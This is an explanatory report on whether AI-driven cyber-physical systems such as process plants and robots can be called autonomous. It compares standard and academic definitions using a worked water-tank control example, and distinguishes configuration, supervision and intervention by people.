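# Can AI-driven cyber-physical systems be called autonomous, and how much human intervention do they retain?

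## What is an AI-driven cyber-physical system, and where do people come in?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process joined to networked computers that sense it, decide what to do and act on it. Examples include oil refineries, power grids, robotic assembly lines and data-centre cooling plants. Conventional software has made many of the decisions in such systems for decades. In an AI-driven system, some of these decisions are made or shaped by a learned model, which is software that gets its behaviour from data or practice rather than from rules written by an engineer. Some people call these systems autonomous and others call them highly automated, often because they are counting different kinds of human work.

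### Where the term came from

Greer, Burns and colleagues found in *Cyber-Physical Systems and Internet of Things* (2019) that published histories generally credit Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation with coining the phrase "cyber-physical systems" in 2006. The foundation held a workshop under that name in October 2006 and later called for research proposals. The number of articles with the phrase in their titles rose from 35 in 2006 to more than 1,000 in 2017.

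The idea is much older. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the Berkeley engineer Edward Lee (2015) traces it to cybernetics, a field that the mathematician Norbert Wiener named after the Greek word for a helmsman. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically, using analogue circuits and mechanical parts where an engineer today would use a computer.

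Definitions differ somewhat in what they require. Lee requires only that computers and physical processes affect each other, usually through feedback. Monostori (2018), writing for production engineers in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, also requires the computers to collaborate and use data services over the internet. A water tank with one controller meets Lee's definition but probably not Monostori's. Gill (2008), in *From Vision to Reality*, listed "high degrees of automation" among the defining traits, along with the ability to reorganise and reconfigure dynamically.

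Some of the 31 definitions that Greer and colleagues compared also count humans as components. This matters to the dispute over autonomy because, if the operator is part of the system, an operator who closes a valve is not intervening from outside.

German industry took up the term in 2013, when a working group set out a national programme called Industrie 4.0 (Industry 4.0 in English). In *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0*, Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig (2013) announced a fourth industrial revolution based on cyber-physical systems, following those of mechanisation, electricity and IT. They described machines, warehouses and production facilities "autonomously exchanging information, triggering actions and controlling each other independently". Most of this was a forecast, but it brought the language of autonomy into factory planning well before learned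 models were much used for control.

### Once round the loop

The smallest working part of a cyber-physical system is the control loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it in a 2023 guide to operational technology, the industry term for computers that run physical equipment. A sensor measures some property of the process and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a value for the manipulated variable, the quantity it can change directly. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the change, the process responds, and the sensor takes the next reading. Each cycle takes between milliseconds and minutes.

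Take a tank that supplies water to a boiler. Water leaves at whatever rate the boiler draws it, and a valve on the inlet lets more in. The setpoint is a level of 50%, and the sensor reads 46%. By far the most common way for a controller to respond is the PID law, which takes its name from its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$u(t) = K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right)$$

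Here $u$ is the controller's output, in this case the valve opening, and $e$ is the error, the setpoint minus the reading. Somebody has to pick the gain $K$ and the times $T_i$ and $T_d$. The first term responds to the current error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing.

The error is 50 − 46 = 4 percentage points. If we leave out the last two terms for now, a controller with a gain of 2 opens the valve by 2 × 4 = 8 percentage points, so a valve that normally stands at 30% goes to 38%. As the level rises, the error shrinks and the valve closes in proportion.

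It won't get all the way back, though. Suppose the boiler is drawing more than usual, and the valve has to stand at 34% to keep the level steady. The controller produces 34% only when $2e = 4$, so the tank settles at 48%. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* describes the early remedy, which was for someone to adjust the constant part of the output (the 30% in this example) by hand until the error was gone. The integral term took over that job. It keeps adding to the output for as long as any error remains, so the tank settles only at 50%. This removed a routine human intervention from process control without any AI. By the broadest definitions of autonomy, it also made the tank autonomous.

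Nobody touches anything while the loop runs, but people made the decisions it depends on. They chose 50% rather than 70%, and a gain of 2. A much higher gain would make the level swing up and down if the valve or sensor had any delay, and a much lower one would make the tank slow to recover. People also set the limits, perhaps that the valve may not open beyond 80% and that an alarm sounds when the level drops below 20%. They also decided that the tank should keep a boiler supplied.

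That last decision is not in the equation. An engineer can double the gain and tell from the tank's behaviour whether that was a good idea. But the loop would still hold the level at 50% if the company had scrapped the boiler and no longer needed the tank.

### The layers above the loop

The controller in a loop is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer onto which engineers load the control program. Kagermann and colleagues date the first one, the Modicon 084, to 1969. In a small installation, a PLC may be the main controller, with no control room above it, and NIST describes such set-ups as running "with minimal human involvement". A machine that runs with little human involvement therefore does not necessarily use AI.

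Larger plants connect their controllers through a distributed control system (DCS), the networked computers and operator screens that run the plant. A supervisory computer sends setpoints to the local controllers and collects readings from them. Operators and engineers use the screens to watch the process, change setpoints and adjust the controllers' parameters. One control loop can also supply the setpoint for another. For example, the tank's level controller might calculate how much water should flow in and pass that figure to a flow controller, which moves the valve.

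Many process plants add advanced process control on top, usually software that uses a mathematical model of the process to predict how several interacting variables will move over the coming minutes or hours. It then picks the setpoints that bring production closest to its limits without crossing them. Refineries have used it for decades. It can trade a little product purity against a little energy. People built the model and entered the prices that decide this trade, although from outside it looks something like judgement.

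Protection is a separate task from control. An interlock is a fixed function that blocks or stops an action when a set condition is met. For example, the pump below the tank will not start if the level is under 10%. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. According to NIST, it is often independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure in one does not disable the other, although some newer designs let the two communicate. When a company reports that an AI has run a process safely by itself, some of that safety may therefore come from equipment that engineers specified before the AI was installed.

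### Four places where AI can enter

In this section, "AI" means machine learning, large language models and agents. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, concentrates on the same technologies, though it also counts the conventional rule-by-rule programs in a PLC as a kind of AI. Its glossary describes AI as working from "human-defined objectives", so by that definition every AI system involves people from the start.

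A learned model is least intrusive when it only advises the operator. It reads plant data and recommends, say, raising the tank level to 55% before the boiler's morning peak. The recommendation takes effect only if the operator acts on it. Most of CISA's examples at the supervisory levels of a plant are of this type: models that flag early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance, or make suggestions to support an operator's decision.

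A model can also change the setpoint itself, for example from 50% to 55%, without anyone's approval. The PID controller still moves the valve. If the model fails, the plant can keep the last setpoint or return to one an operator chose, and the PID controller keeps running as before.

Alternatively, the model can replace the PID law and set the manipulated variable, here the valve opening, directly. Engineers often build such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that people have defined. For the tank, the reward might be high when the level is near 50% and lower whenever the valve moves sharply. A controller of this kind runs a distillation column at an ENEOS chemical plant in Japan. If it fails, no PID loop is already running underneath, so the plant needs a way to hand the valve back to a conventional controller or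 to a person.

CISA describes AI that directly influences control as "active", in contrast to more passive systems. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and therefore recommends limiting active control without a human in the loop. The warning applies both to AI that writes setpoints and to AI that moves valves, but CISA does not distinguish between the two. This obscures how much conventional control remains under the model, and therefore how much a person has to do when something goes wrong.

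The fourth place is planning and engineering, where the model writes the PLC program, picks the gain, or works out which machine should do which job, but does not run the process. CISA lists AI for "engineering and modifying control" among the features to expect in vendors' devices. An LLM agent, software in which a large language model interprets a task and chooses actions or commands, could do this work. Given a request for a new product, an agent might draft the control program and test it on a digital twin, a software representation of the plant that is updated with incoming data to match the real one. Simulated plants are also useful for reinforcement learning, since trial and error on a real boiler is expensive.

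In December 2025, CISA still placed language models mostly in the business networks above the plant, and judged that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Even so, planning and engineering is the entry point that matters most to this report's question. An agent that designs the controller takes over work from the people who decide how the plant will behave, while AI in the other three places takes over work from operators.

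### Configuration, supervision and intervention

People are involved in these systems in three ways. Configuration sets a system's goals, models, parameters, limits and connections. Supervision means watching a running system with the power to change or stop it. Intervention is a human action that changes the running system's behaviour. The three differ largely in timing. An engineer who sets the tank's target to 50% before start-up is configuring it, and an operator who changes the target to 55% mid-shift is intervening.

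People use the phrase "human in the loop" for quite different jobs. NIST applies it to monitoring systems with no automatic link between sensor and actuator, as when a server room overheats and staff respond to the alarm by switching on another air conditioner. CISA applies it to operators who put an AI's recommendations through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes, and also to points at which a person can step in while an AI is updating the control logic.

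A system can need no human work of one kind and a great deal of another. Suppose an engineer spends two days setting up the tank's loop, and for the following year an operator is always on duty but never has to touch it. That is 16 hours of configuration, 8,760 hours of supervision (shared, in a real control room, with many other loops) and no interventions. Now suppose the company replaces the PID controller with one trained by reinforcement learning, and an engineer spends six months, or about 1,000 hours, building a simulator, writing the reward and testing the result. There are still no interventions, but configuration time has gone up about sixtyfold. The vendor can truthfully report that the tank runs without human intervention, even though it takes far more human work than before.

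Conversely, a warehouse robot that nobody watches but that signals for help twice a day when it gets stuck has regular interventions without supervision. Human involvement can also change over time within a single plant. NIST recommends designing systems to degrade gracefully, from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation with operators more involved, to manual operation with no automation. A yearly average of human involvement would not describe any of these states.

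No single number can therefore measure how much human intervention these systems retain. Adding up the hours people spend doesn't work, because an hour of one task can matter far more than an hour of another. An engineer who spends an afternoon writing a reward function can determine what a controller pursues for years. An operator watching a steady screen changes nothing on most afternoons, but on one of them may prevent an explosion. Nobody can check a claim that a plant is "95% autonomous" until the person making it says what kind of human involvement makes up the other 5% and under what operating conditions they measured it.

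## What separates automated from autonomous control?

The water tank with its PID controller is automated, and by the broadest definitions it is also autonomous, because they require only that nobody intervenes while it runs. Stricter definitions also exclude a system if an engineer has to adjust it when conditions change, if somebody oversees it, or if people chose its goal.

### The standard definitions

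The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) vocabulary of technical terms defines "automatic" as describing a process or equipment that "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention", as quoted in Xia's (2026) University of Stuttgart doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*. Electropedia, the vocabulary's online edition, defines a manual process as one that requires human intervention under specified conditions (*manual*, 2013).

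A system is automatic only "under specified conditions", so the word "automatic" means little until someone names those conditions. The tank is automatic while the boiler draws a normal amount of water, but it is manual at start-up if an operator has to fill it by hand. Under Electropedia's *degree of automation* (2013), even "fully automatic" means that every function is automatic except switching the system on and off, which is left to people.

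The German standards body DIN described automation by how it works inside. *Industrial autonomous systems* (Müller, Müller and colleagues, 2021) paraphrases DIN 19233 as saying that an automation system either carries out predetermined decision rules step by step or runs a process continuously according to defined relationships. The PID equation is one such relationship. DIN 19233, *Control technology* (1998), was only a pre-standard, and DIN has since withdrawn it, but Electropedia's entry *automaton* (2013) has nearly the same definition.

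The IEC's examples of automata include a temperature controller, a lathe and a vending machine. The vending machine checks the coin and the stock, then either releases the item or returns the coin. The IEC treats a choice like this, based on inputs or on the machine's internal state, as an essential trait of a program-controlled automaton. A vendor's claim that a system "makes its own decisions" therefore doesn't show that the system is more than automated.

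ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the international standard for AI vocabulary. It defines "automated" almost as the IEC defines "automatic", with "system" in place of "equipment". Its definition of "autonomous" is far more demanding. An autonomous system must be able to modify "its intended domain of use or goal", and to do so "without external intervention, control or oversight". The tank does not meet this definition because its controller cannot change its setpoint, let alone decide to do something other than supply a boiler.

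In this vocabulary, the opposite of "autonomous" is "heteronomous", which describes a system constrained by outside intervention, control or oversight. A system can be both automated and heteronomous, and ISO/IEC define even an AI agent as an "automated" entity. A draft of a companion document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), applies "heteronomous" more broadly, to a spectrum from direct control to no external control, so under that usage a lack of external control does not by itself make a system autonomous.

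bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, objects that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others in which people fix the goal in advance. There is also a practical problem. Read literally, the definition makes almost no industrial controller autonomous, so it is of little help in telling one plant from another.

### A broad sense and a narrow one

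Müller and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart tried to find out what engineers mean by "autonomous". They searched Google Scholar for "autonomic", "autonomous system" and "autonomy", which returned more than 200,000 publications. They sampled from the results, sorted by relevance, and looked for papers that defined autonomous systems, listed their attributes or criticised existing definitions. They decided to read at least 100 papers and continue until ten more added no new concept, and they stopped at about 200.

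This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it doesn't measure how common each one is. Müller and colleagues say that most definitions mention the same four characteristics "more or less explicitly", but they publish no counts, so their definition is better read as a proposal than as the majority view.

By one account, the word "autonomy", from the Greek for self-governing, originally referred to a person's or a nation's right to run its own affairs. In the second half of the twentieth century, engineers debating how to divide work between people and machines began using it to describe a property of machines. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank ranked levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer does the whole job if it decides the job needs doing, and also decides whether to tell the human.

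This way of thinking produced the broad sense of autonomy, the absence of human intervention. Task difficulty was a separate matter, so a trivial machine could be fully autonomous. Later writers found this too simple and added requirements from artificial intelligence, such as solving problems the system has no program for or making decisions with incomplete information, which led to the narrow sense.

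The definitions in the survey still vary considerably. Some writers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives to perform given tasks without human intervention. Others require it to be completely self-determined, and one group expects it to justify its actions using its sensor measurements.

Müller and colleagues' own version of the narrow sense is a "delimited technical system" that "systematically and without external intervention, achieves its set objectives despite uncertain environmental conditions". They break this down into four characteristics:

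- *Systematic process execution* is the ability to carry out modelled processes. The tank's PID controller has it.
- *Adaptability* is the ability to change shape or behaviour automatically, so as to reach the goals when the environment changes.
- *Self-governance* is the ability to manage the system's own resources for those goals without outside interference.
- *Self-containedness* means that the system has precisely and completely formulated goals and scope, including the times or states in which it does not rely on people and the services it guarantees.

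Self-containedness depends on how well people have specified the machine, whereas the other three items on the list are things a machine can do. So on this definition a system needs careful human work before it can be autonomous, and two otherwise identical machines could differ in autonomy because one has a better specification.

### Three classes, and a robot in a flexible factory

Müller and colleagues use these characteristics to sort industrial systems into three classes. A classic automation system executes a process engineers defined in advance, and normally cannot adapt to an uncertain environment without outside help. An intelligent automation system can adapt, but may need an operator or knowledge engineer to do part of the adapting. An autonomous system adapts without human intervention, governs itself and is self-contained. It also has what they call the "confidence to act without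 the explicit consent of a human operator".

Suppose a plant uses a model to predict how a tank will respond, and an engineer retrains the model every month as the equipment ages. The plant is intelligent in this scheme because it adapts, but it is not autonomous because an engineer does the retraining, even if no operator touches the controls all year.

Their main example of an autonomous system is a mobile robot in ARENA2036, a research factory where their institute built a flexible production line with KUKA, TRUMPF and Siemens. The line makes a model car from four pieces of sheet metal. It has a welding machine, a warehouse for the metal parts, a control cabinet and the robot, which carries parts between the stations. It has no fixed conveyor, and staff can move the warehouse.

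When the warehouse moves, the robot finds it again using wireless communication and its own sensors. A camera lets it pick out the right sheets for different variants of the car. Müller and colleagues match this behaviour to their four characteristics. Ordinary control loops give the robot systematic process execution, and finding the moved warehouse shows adaptability. The robot also evaluates its own grip, manages its battery and gets the right part to the welding machine in time, which they count as self-governance. For self-containedness, they point to its digital twin, which describes its interfaces, its services and the systems around it.

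Two of these matches are open to doubt. Elsewhere in the paper, Müller and colleagues describe the control of uncertainty as solving problems "for which no solution path is pre-programmed". But engineers knew that the warehouse would move, and they installed sensors and algorithms to find it. Only its new location was unknown in advance. The evidence for self-containedness also shifts from precisely formulated goals and scope to information that the robot has about itself. The case describes the robot's design, and Müller and colleagues do not report how long the robot ran or how often staff had to help it.

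They also classify two other systems as autonomous. One is a network of small power grids whose software agents balance supply and demand through an electronic marketplace and restart the network after a blackout. The other is roadside equipment that calibrates its own sensors in fog or changing light, excludes units that misbehave, and sends traffic information to vehicles.

Müller and colleagues call most of the vehicles that receive this information intelligent automated systems rather than autonomous ones. Their reason is that the vehicles' scope lacks self-containedness, not that a driver still has to pay attention. They give this reason in a single sentence, and presumably mean that the roadside equipment has a short list of services in one place, whereas nobody can write down everything a car may meet and must do. If so, narrowing a machine's job can make it more autonomous, and a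 shuttle on one fenced route might qualify when a more capable car does not. This makes more sense if the label is used to decide when a plant's control room can be left empty, though it seems backwards if autonomy is a measure of capability.

The robot also depends on other machines, so under some usages it would not be autonomous. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society SAE's guide to its levels of driving automation, prefers the term "cooperative" for systems that rely on outside entities. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, instead holds that autonomy generally needs networking, and calls a networked system an "open" autonomous system. Fraunhofer's usage is more workable for connected industrial systems. Monostori's definition of a cyber-physical system includes collaboration between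 computers, so under SAE's usage such a system could never be autonomous.

### Where other writers draw the line

Xia divides automation systems into two classes that cannot overlap. An automaton follows predefined logic in a closed, fully predictable environment. An autonomous system works under "open and partially unpredictable input conditions", interprets its context and adjusts its behaviour to reach an objective. Xia includes no third class for systems that are intelligent but still need an engineer. Xia wrote the thesis at the same institute as Müller and colleagues, under one of the survey's co-authors, so the similarity between the two accounts is not independent support for either.

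Xia's thesis requires an autonomous system to reason while it runs, and defines reasoning as turning inputs into outputs that serve an objective through intermediate steps. This test is loose enough for a PID controller to pass, since it keeps a tank's level steady by calculating an error, then an integral, then a valve opening. The controller doesn't count as autonomous mostly because of the other half of the definition, which requires an unpredictable environment and the freedom to respond to it in ways that nobody specified beforehand.

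In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) defines autonomy as an agent's capacity "to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means", without human intervention, while adapting to changes in its environment. He divides this capacity into five functions. Perception extracts meaning from ambiguous sensor data. Reflection builds and updates a model of the environment. Goal management selects the most suitable goal, and planning works out how to reach it. Self-adaptation adjusts the other four functions through learning and reasoning.

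Sifakis considers an agent autonomous if it uses at least one of these functions. A thermostat uses none, because it switches the heater on at one temperature and off at another, its goals are fixed, and a temperature reading needs no interpretation. Similarly, he attributes the autonomy in a factory to the qualified staff who handle supervision and coordination while PLCs automate production.

Sifakis's chess-playing robot shows how far his one-function test is from the Stuttgart definitions. The robot can see the whole board, and he describes its environment as free of uncertainty, but it is autonomous by his test because it has to choose among strategies and plan its moves. The definitions given by Müller and colleagues and by Xia include uncertainty in the environment, so the robot would meet them only if the opponent's next move counts as uncertainty. In an earlier paper, *System Design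 in the Era of IoT* (2018), Sifakis treats the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the mission and the absence of human intervention as separate factors in autonomy, which explains why a hard task can count even without uncertainty in the environment.

Hrabia and colleagues keep to the broad sense of "autonomous". In a passage that Müller and colleagues quote, they write that "an automation system is autonomous but is usually not an intelligent system". This reverses the Stuttgart hierarchy of Müller and colleagues, in which every autonomous system is an automation system but few automation systems are autonomous. Hrabia and colleagues use a separate word, "autonomic", for systems that configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves.

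Facts about the machine can't settle this disagreement, since both groups could agree on every fact about the tank. The broad sense has a drawback, though. If a thermostat is already autonomous, a company that replaces its PID loops with AI cannot use the word to describe what it has gained.

### Programmed or learned?

A popular distinction, which avoids most of these complications, is whether a system is programmed or learns. Bacidore's *Why Plant Managers Care About Outcomes, Not AI* quotes Cyril Perducat, then chief technology officer of the equipment maker Rockwell Automation, at a trade event in 2023: "Automated systems are programmed, and autonomous systems are learned." Perducat added that autonomous systems adapt through continuous learning, while people have to reprogram automated ones.

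Self-tuning controllers are a problem for this criterion. They belong to adaptive control, a field that doesn't require neural networks and that IEEE's *Adaptive Control* dates to the 1950s. Electropedia's *adaptive control* (2013) defines it as feedback control in which the controller's parameters or structure change automatically to make up for changing conditions.

Here is how a simple one could work on the tank. Let $u$ be how far the valve stands open beyond the position that holds the level steady, and let $\Delta y$ be the change in level over the next minute, both in percentage points. The engineer assumes that

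$$\Delta y = b\,u$$

where $b$ is the strength of the valve's effect. The controller sets $u = Ke$, with $e$ the error and $K$ the gain. To remove half the error in a minute, $K$ has to be $0.5/b$. If $b$ is 0.25, the right gain is 2. An error of 4 points then opens the valve by 8, and the level rises by 2 in the first minute.

Now suppose the water pressure at the inlet drops and $b$ falls to 0.125. (Leave aside the change in the steady position, which an integral term can correct.) The same 8 points of valve opening raise the level by only 1 point, a quarter of the error. A controller with a fixed gain stays sluggish until an engineer retunes it. A self-tuning controller estimates $b$ from its own recent data and recalculates the gain:

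$$\hat{b} = \frac{\sum_i u_i\,\Delta y_i}{\sum_i u_i^2}, \qquad K = \frac{0.5}{\hat{b}}$$

From the last minute alone, the controller estimates $\hat{b} = (8 \times 1)/8^2 = 0.125$ and raises the gain to 4. With an error of 3 points remaining, it opens the valve by 12 and the level rises by 1.5, so it is again removing half the error per minute. In practice, the controller would use many readings because each one is noisy.

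This controller adapts continuously without anyone reprogramming it, but an engineer programmed every step of the adaptation, including the model, the estimator and the target of one half. So it is programmed and also learns in a modest sense. Refineries have long run model-based software that handles many interacting variables, so Perducat's description of automated systems as limited to simple linear problems with few variables does not make the criterion work either.

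The self-tuning controller copes with changes of unknown size, but only of a kind its designer expected, much as the ARENA2036 robot copes with a warehouse that has moved. This limit matters more than its lack of AI. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 46%. The valve opens, the reading does not change, and the estimate of $b$ falls towards zero. The formula keeps raising the gain, and the valve goes to its upper limit while the tank overflows. An ordinary PID controller would also open the valve, but more slowly, through its integral term. An engineer can prevent the worst of this by setting a minimum for the estimate, but only if they anticipate the problem.

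A controller trained by reinforcement learning can also fail the criterion. Suppose engineers train a neural network on a simulated tank, then freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before connecting it to the real valve. They have good reason to do so, since tests of the network stay valid only while it remains unchanged. The network meets Perducat's slogan because it has learned, but it fails his added requirement of continuous learning because it has stopped. ISO/IEC likewise reserve "continuous learning" for training that goes on while a system is in operation.

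The frozen network may still adjust its behaviour. If it takes the last ten minutes of readings as input, and its training included periods of low water pressure, it can open the valve further when the level responds weakly. This would look much like self-tuning from the control room. If the sensor sticks and the training included nothing similar, nobody can be confident of what the network will do.

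Fraunhofer IESE draws the boundary at this last point. It calls a system automated if we know for sure how it will behave in a given situation, and autonomous if we are unsure. It recommends surrounding unpredictable, AI-based parts with automated monitors that keep them within safe limits. That recommendation is sensible engineering, but the definition makes autonomy depend on what the observer knows. The same controller could be automated for the person who designed it and autonomous for a new operator. A badly documented PLC program would also become more autonomous as the people who understood it retired, even if the program itself stayed the same.

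Sifakis argues that autonomy should depend on what a system does, not on the technique used to build it. An example with the tank supports him. Engineers could train a network to copy the tank's PID law so closely that the valve moved identically under either controller. If training made a controller autonomous, the tank would be autonomous with the network and automated with the PID controller, although no operator or safety inspector could detect a difference. Müller and colleagues do not require learning either. They list it among 21 abilities collected from the literature and note that the necessary abilities differ from case to case.

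### Five systems compared

LLM agents are even harder to classify. In Xia's description, the agent combines a written instruction with text about the task and the plant's current state, and software turns the model's answer into commands. The model's weights are usually fixed while it works, as in the frozen controller. But an engineer can change the agent's behaviour by rewriting the instruction, and the agent can take on a task described in ordinary language even if nobody has written a procedure for it.

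The table compares a room thermostat with four ways of running the tank. Here the LLM agent receives the task of keeping the boiler supplied, reads the plant data and changes setpoints without asking for approval. Some verdicts come directly from the sources. Sifakis discusses the thermostat, the IEC classes a controller in a loop as an automaton, and Xia counts LLM agents as autonomous by design. The other verdicts apply each definition to a case its writers did not discuss, and the frozen controller in particular could be classified either way.

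| Definition | Thermostat | PID loop | Self-tuning controller | Frozen reinforcement-learning controller | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic for the IEC and ISO/IEC; already autonomous for Hrabia and colleagues | Yes: switches the heater unaided | Yes: moves the valve unaided | Yes: also retunes itself unaided | Yes: moves the valve unaided | Yes: would be no if a person had to approve each command |
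| Automaton in Electropedia | Yes: follows two switching rules | Yes: its equation is a defined relationship | Yes: its tuning formula is defined too | Yes, read literally: fixed weights link each input to an output | Unclear: fixed weights, but no given decision rules |
| Autonomous for ISO/IEC | No: cannot change its target | No: cannot change its setpoint or purpose | No: changes its gain, not its goal | No: people fixed its task and reward | No: would need to change its goal or domain of use without oversight |
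| Autonomous for Müller and colleagues | No: does not adapt | No: an engineer has to retune it | No: adapts, but manages no resources | No: may adapt, but manages no resources | Possibly: if it manages its own resources and has a precise scope |
| Autonomous for Xia | No: fixed rule in a predictable setting | No: predefined control law | No: predefined tuning logic | Borderline: handles varied conditions, but does not interpret new tasks | Yes: interprets task and context as it runs |
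| Autonomous for Sifakis | No: explicit controller with fixed goals | No: same reason | Yes, in part: updates a model and adapts to it | Probably not: fixed policy, and level readings need no interpretation | Yes: interprets data and plans |
| Autonomous by Perducat's test, as Bacidore reports it | No: programmed | No: programmed | Mixed: adapts continuously, but by a programmed method | Mixed: learned, but no longer learns | Mixed: learned, but its weights are usually fixed |
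| Autonomous for Fraunhofer IESE | No: behaviour known for sure | No: engineers can calculate its response | No: harder to predict, but traceable | Yes: response to unfamiliar conditions is uncertain | Yes: same reason, with a wider range of possible actions |

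## Can a system be autonomous if people set its goals?

The ISO/IEC definition is the only definition of "autonomous" in the table that all five systems fail, and they fail it because people decided what they are for. The reasoning behind this verdict does not depend on how capable a system is:

1. To be autonomous is to give oneself the law one acts under.
2. A machine's final goal plays the part of that law, because everything else the machine does serves it.
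3. Owners and engineers give industrial systems their final goals.
4. Therefore industrial systems are not autonomous, whatever they work out for themselves in between.

A final goal is what a system is ultimately for, and an instrumental goal is an intermediate aim it adopts to achieve the final one. The tank's final goal is to keep a boiler supplied with water, and raising the level to 55% before the morning peak is an instrumental one. Hardly anyone disputes premise 3, since no plant would buy a controller that might choose to stop supplying the boiler. The disagreement is over the first two premises.

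### From nations to steam engines

Premise 1 follows the Greek root of "autonomy", which joins "self" and "law". Müller and colleagues write that autonomy "changed from a right to a property" when engineers took the word over from law and philosophy. It had been a claim against others, such as a nation's right to govern itself, and became something engineers could look for in a machine. Engineers began to ask what capabilities a system needs to "act meaningfully without external interference". That question leaves out where the system's goals come from, which the strict argument takes into account.

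The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Defense Department, traces the engineering use of the word "autonomy" to the fly-ball governor on steam engines. Two weights spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. The governor by itself regulates the engine to a speed that a person chose. If the Board is right (it cites no source), engineers never meant the word to exclude machines whose goals people had set.

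The legal sense of "autonomous" supports premise 1 less than one might expect. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) use an "autonomous region" to illustrate self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. But real autonomous regions have only some of this freedom. South Tyrol, for example, makes its own laws on housing and roads, but under a statute that is part of Italy's constitutional law.

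Bradshaw and colleagues identify a second everyday sense of autonomy, self-sufficiency, as when the French call a person who can live independently *autonome*. A plant that runs for a month without help is self-sufficient, but the strict argument is only about self-directedness. A vendor and a philosopher can therefore agree on what the plant does and still disagree about whether to call it autonomous.

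### Support for the strict view

Some researchers on software agents hold a view close to premise 1. Bradshaw and colleagues report that Michael Luck and his co-authors wanted to make generating one's own goals the defining feature of autonomy.

In *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, Lodwich (2016) reaches the strict conclusion with a different argument. On his "systemic" account, which he borrows partly from theorists of biology, a system is autonomous to the extent that it maintains its own structure and resists outside attempts to control it. Even a rock has a little autonomy in this sense. Manufacturers instead want machines that take less effort to command, so Lodwich concludes that "technical products shall not be autonomous". A highly automated plant would become autonomous if its operators were locked out, which everyone would treat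 as a failure.

Lodwich's essay, which he describes as opinionated, is persuasive about what buyers want but weaker on how the word "autonomous" is used. He sees industry gradually replacing it with "automatic", but his main example is SAE's standard, and five years later Müller and colleagues complained that companies advertised highly automated systems as autonomous. In *Heteronomous humans and autonomous agents*, Ekbia (2015) finds a conflict within AI research, where researchers try to build systems complex enough to start actions on their own and simple enough for people to understand and control.

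The best-known official advice against the word "autonomous" comes from SAE International, whose current guide to driving automation (April 2021) lists it as deprecated, together with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". SAE objects that in casual use "autonomous" has come to mean the same as "automated", which hides whether a vehicle relies on outside entities for important functions. People also use the word inconsistently, sometimes for full automation only and sometimes for every level.

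Only the last of SAE's objections to the word "autonomous" is the strict argument. In law, autonomy means the capacity for self-governance, and SAE calls "autonomous" a "misnomer" because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users. But SAE accepts in the same document that some of these systems "may indeed be autonomous" in the older robotics sense, if they perform all their functions independently and self-sufficiently. It also allows the most automated systems to delay a user's request to disengage, so they don't always obey their users, although people designed these exceptions too.

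Following an algorithm does not show that a vehicle lacks autonomy, because all software follows algorithms, and so would a program that rewrote its own goals. An engineer named Nicols makes the opposite argument in SAE Update (2022), warning that "autonomous" suggests "almost like a selfgovernance" when the vehicles are programmed and "follow an algorithm".

SAE's advice on "autonomous vehicle" is more useful for industry. SAE also discourages "automated vehicle", because the driving is automated rather than the vehicle, and one vehicle can have several features at different levels of automation. "Autonomous plant" has the same fault, since the tank may run all day without an operator but still need one to fill it at start-up. The wording may change, because ISO has listed its joint edition with SAE for revision.

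The strict argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but that may not be much of an achievement. Commentators in *Emergence of Autonomy in Contemporary Artificial Agents* (2008) accepted a paper's conclusion that artificial systems lack genuine autonomy, but complained that it was "a simple consequence of the definitions adopted". Similarly, anyone who grants premises 1 and 2 can conclude that no industrial system is autonomous without examining one.

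Premise 1 may also exclude people, because parents, schools and employers give us many of our goals. In an interview quoted in Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis called autonomy free of all external influence a "philosophical fantasy". A defender of the premise could weaken it to require only that an autonomous being can examine the goals it was given and drop some of them. Most adults can do this, but the tank's controller cannot. An LLM agent is a harder case because it can criticize its task sensibly. But it cannot abandon the task unless its permissions allow it to, and a plant's engineers have strong reasons not to allow that.

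### Final goals fixed, instrumental goals free

Müller and colleagues accept premise 3 and build it into their account of autonomy. In their account, engineers freeze the final goals "before the autonomy starts", and the system may then derive instrumental goals by itself. They take the terms "final" and "instrumental" goals from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, a controller would not acquire purposes of its own just by becoming more capable.

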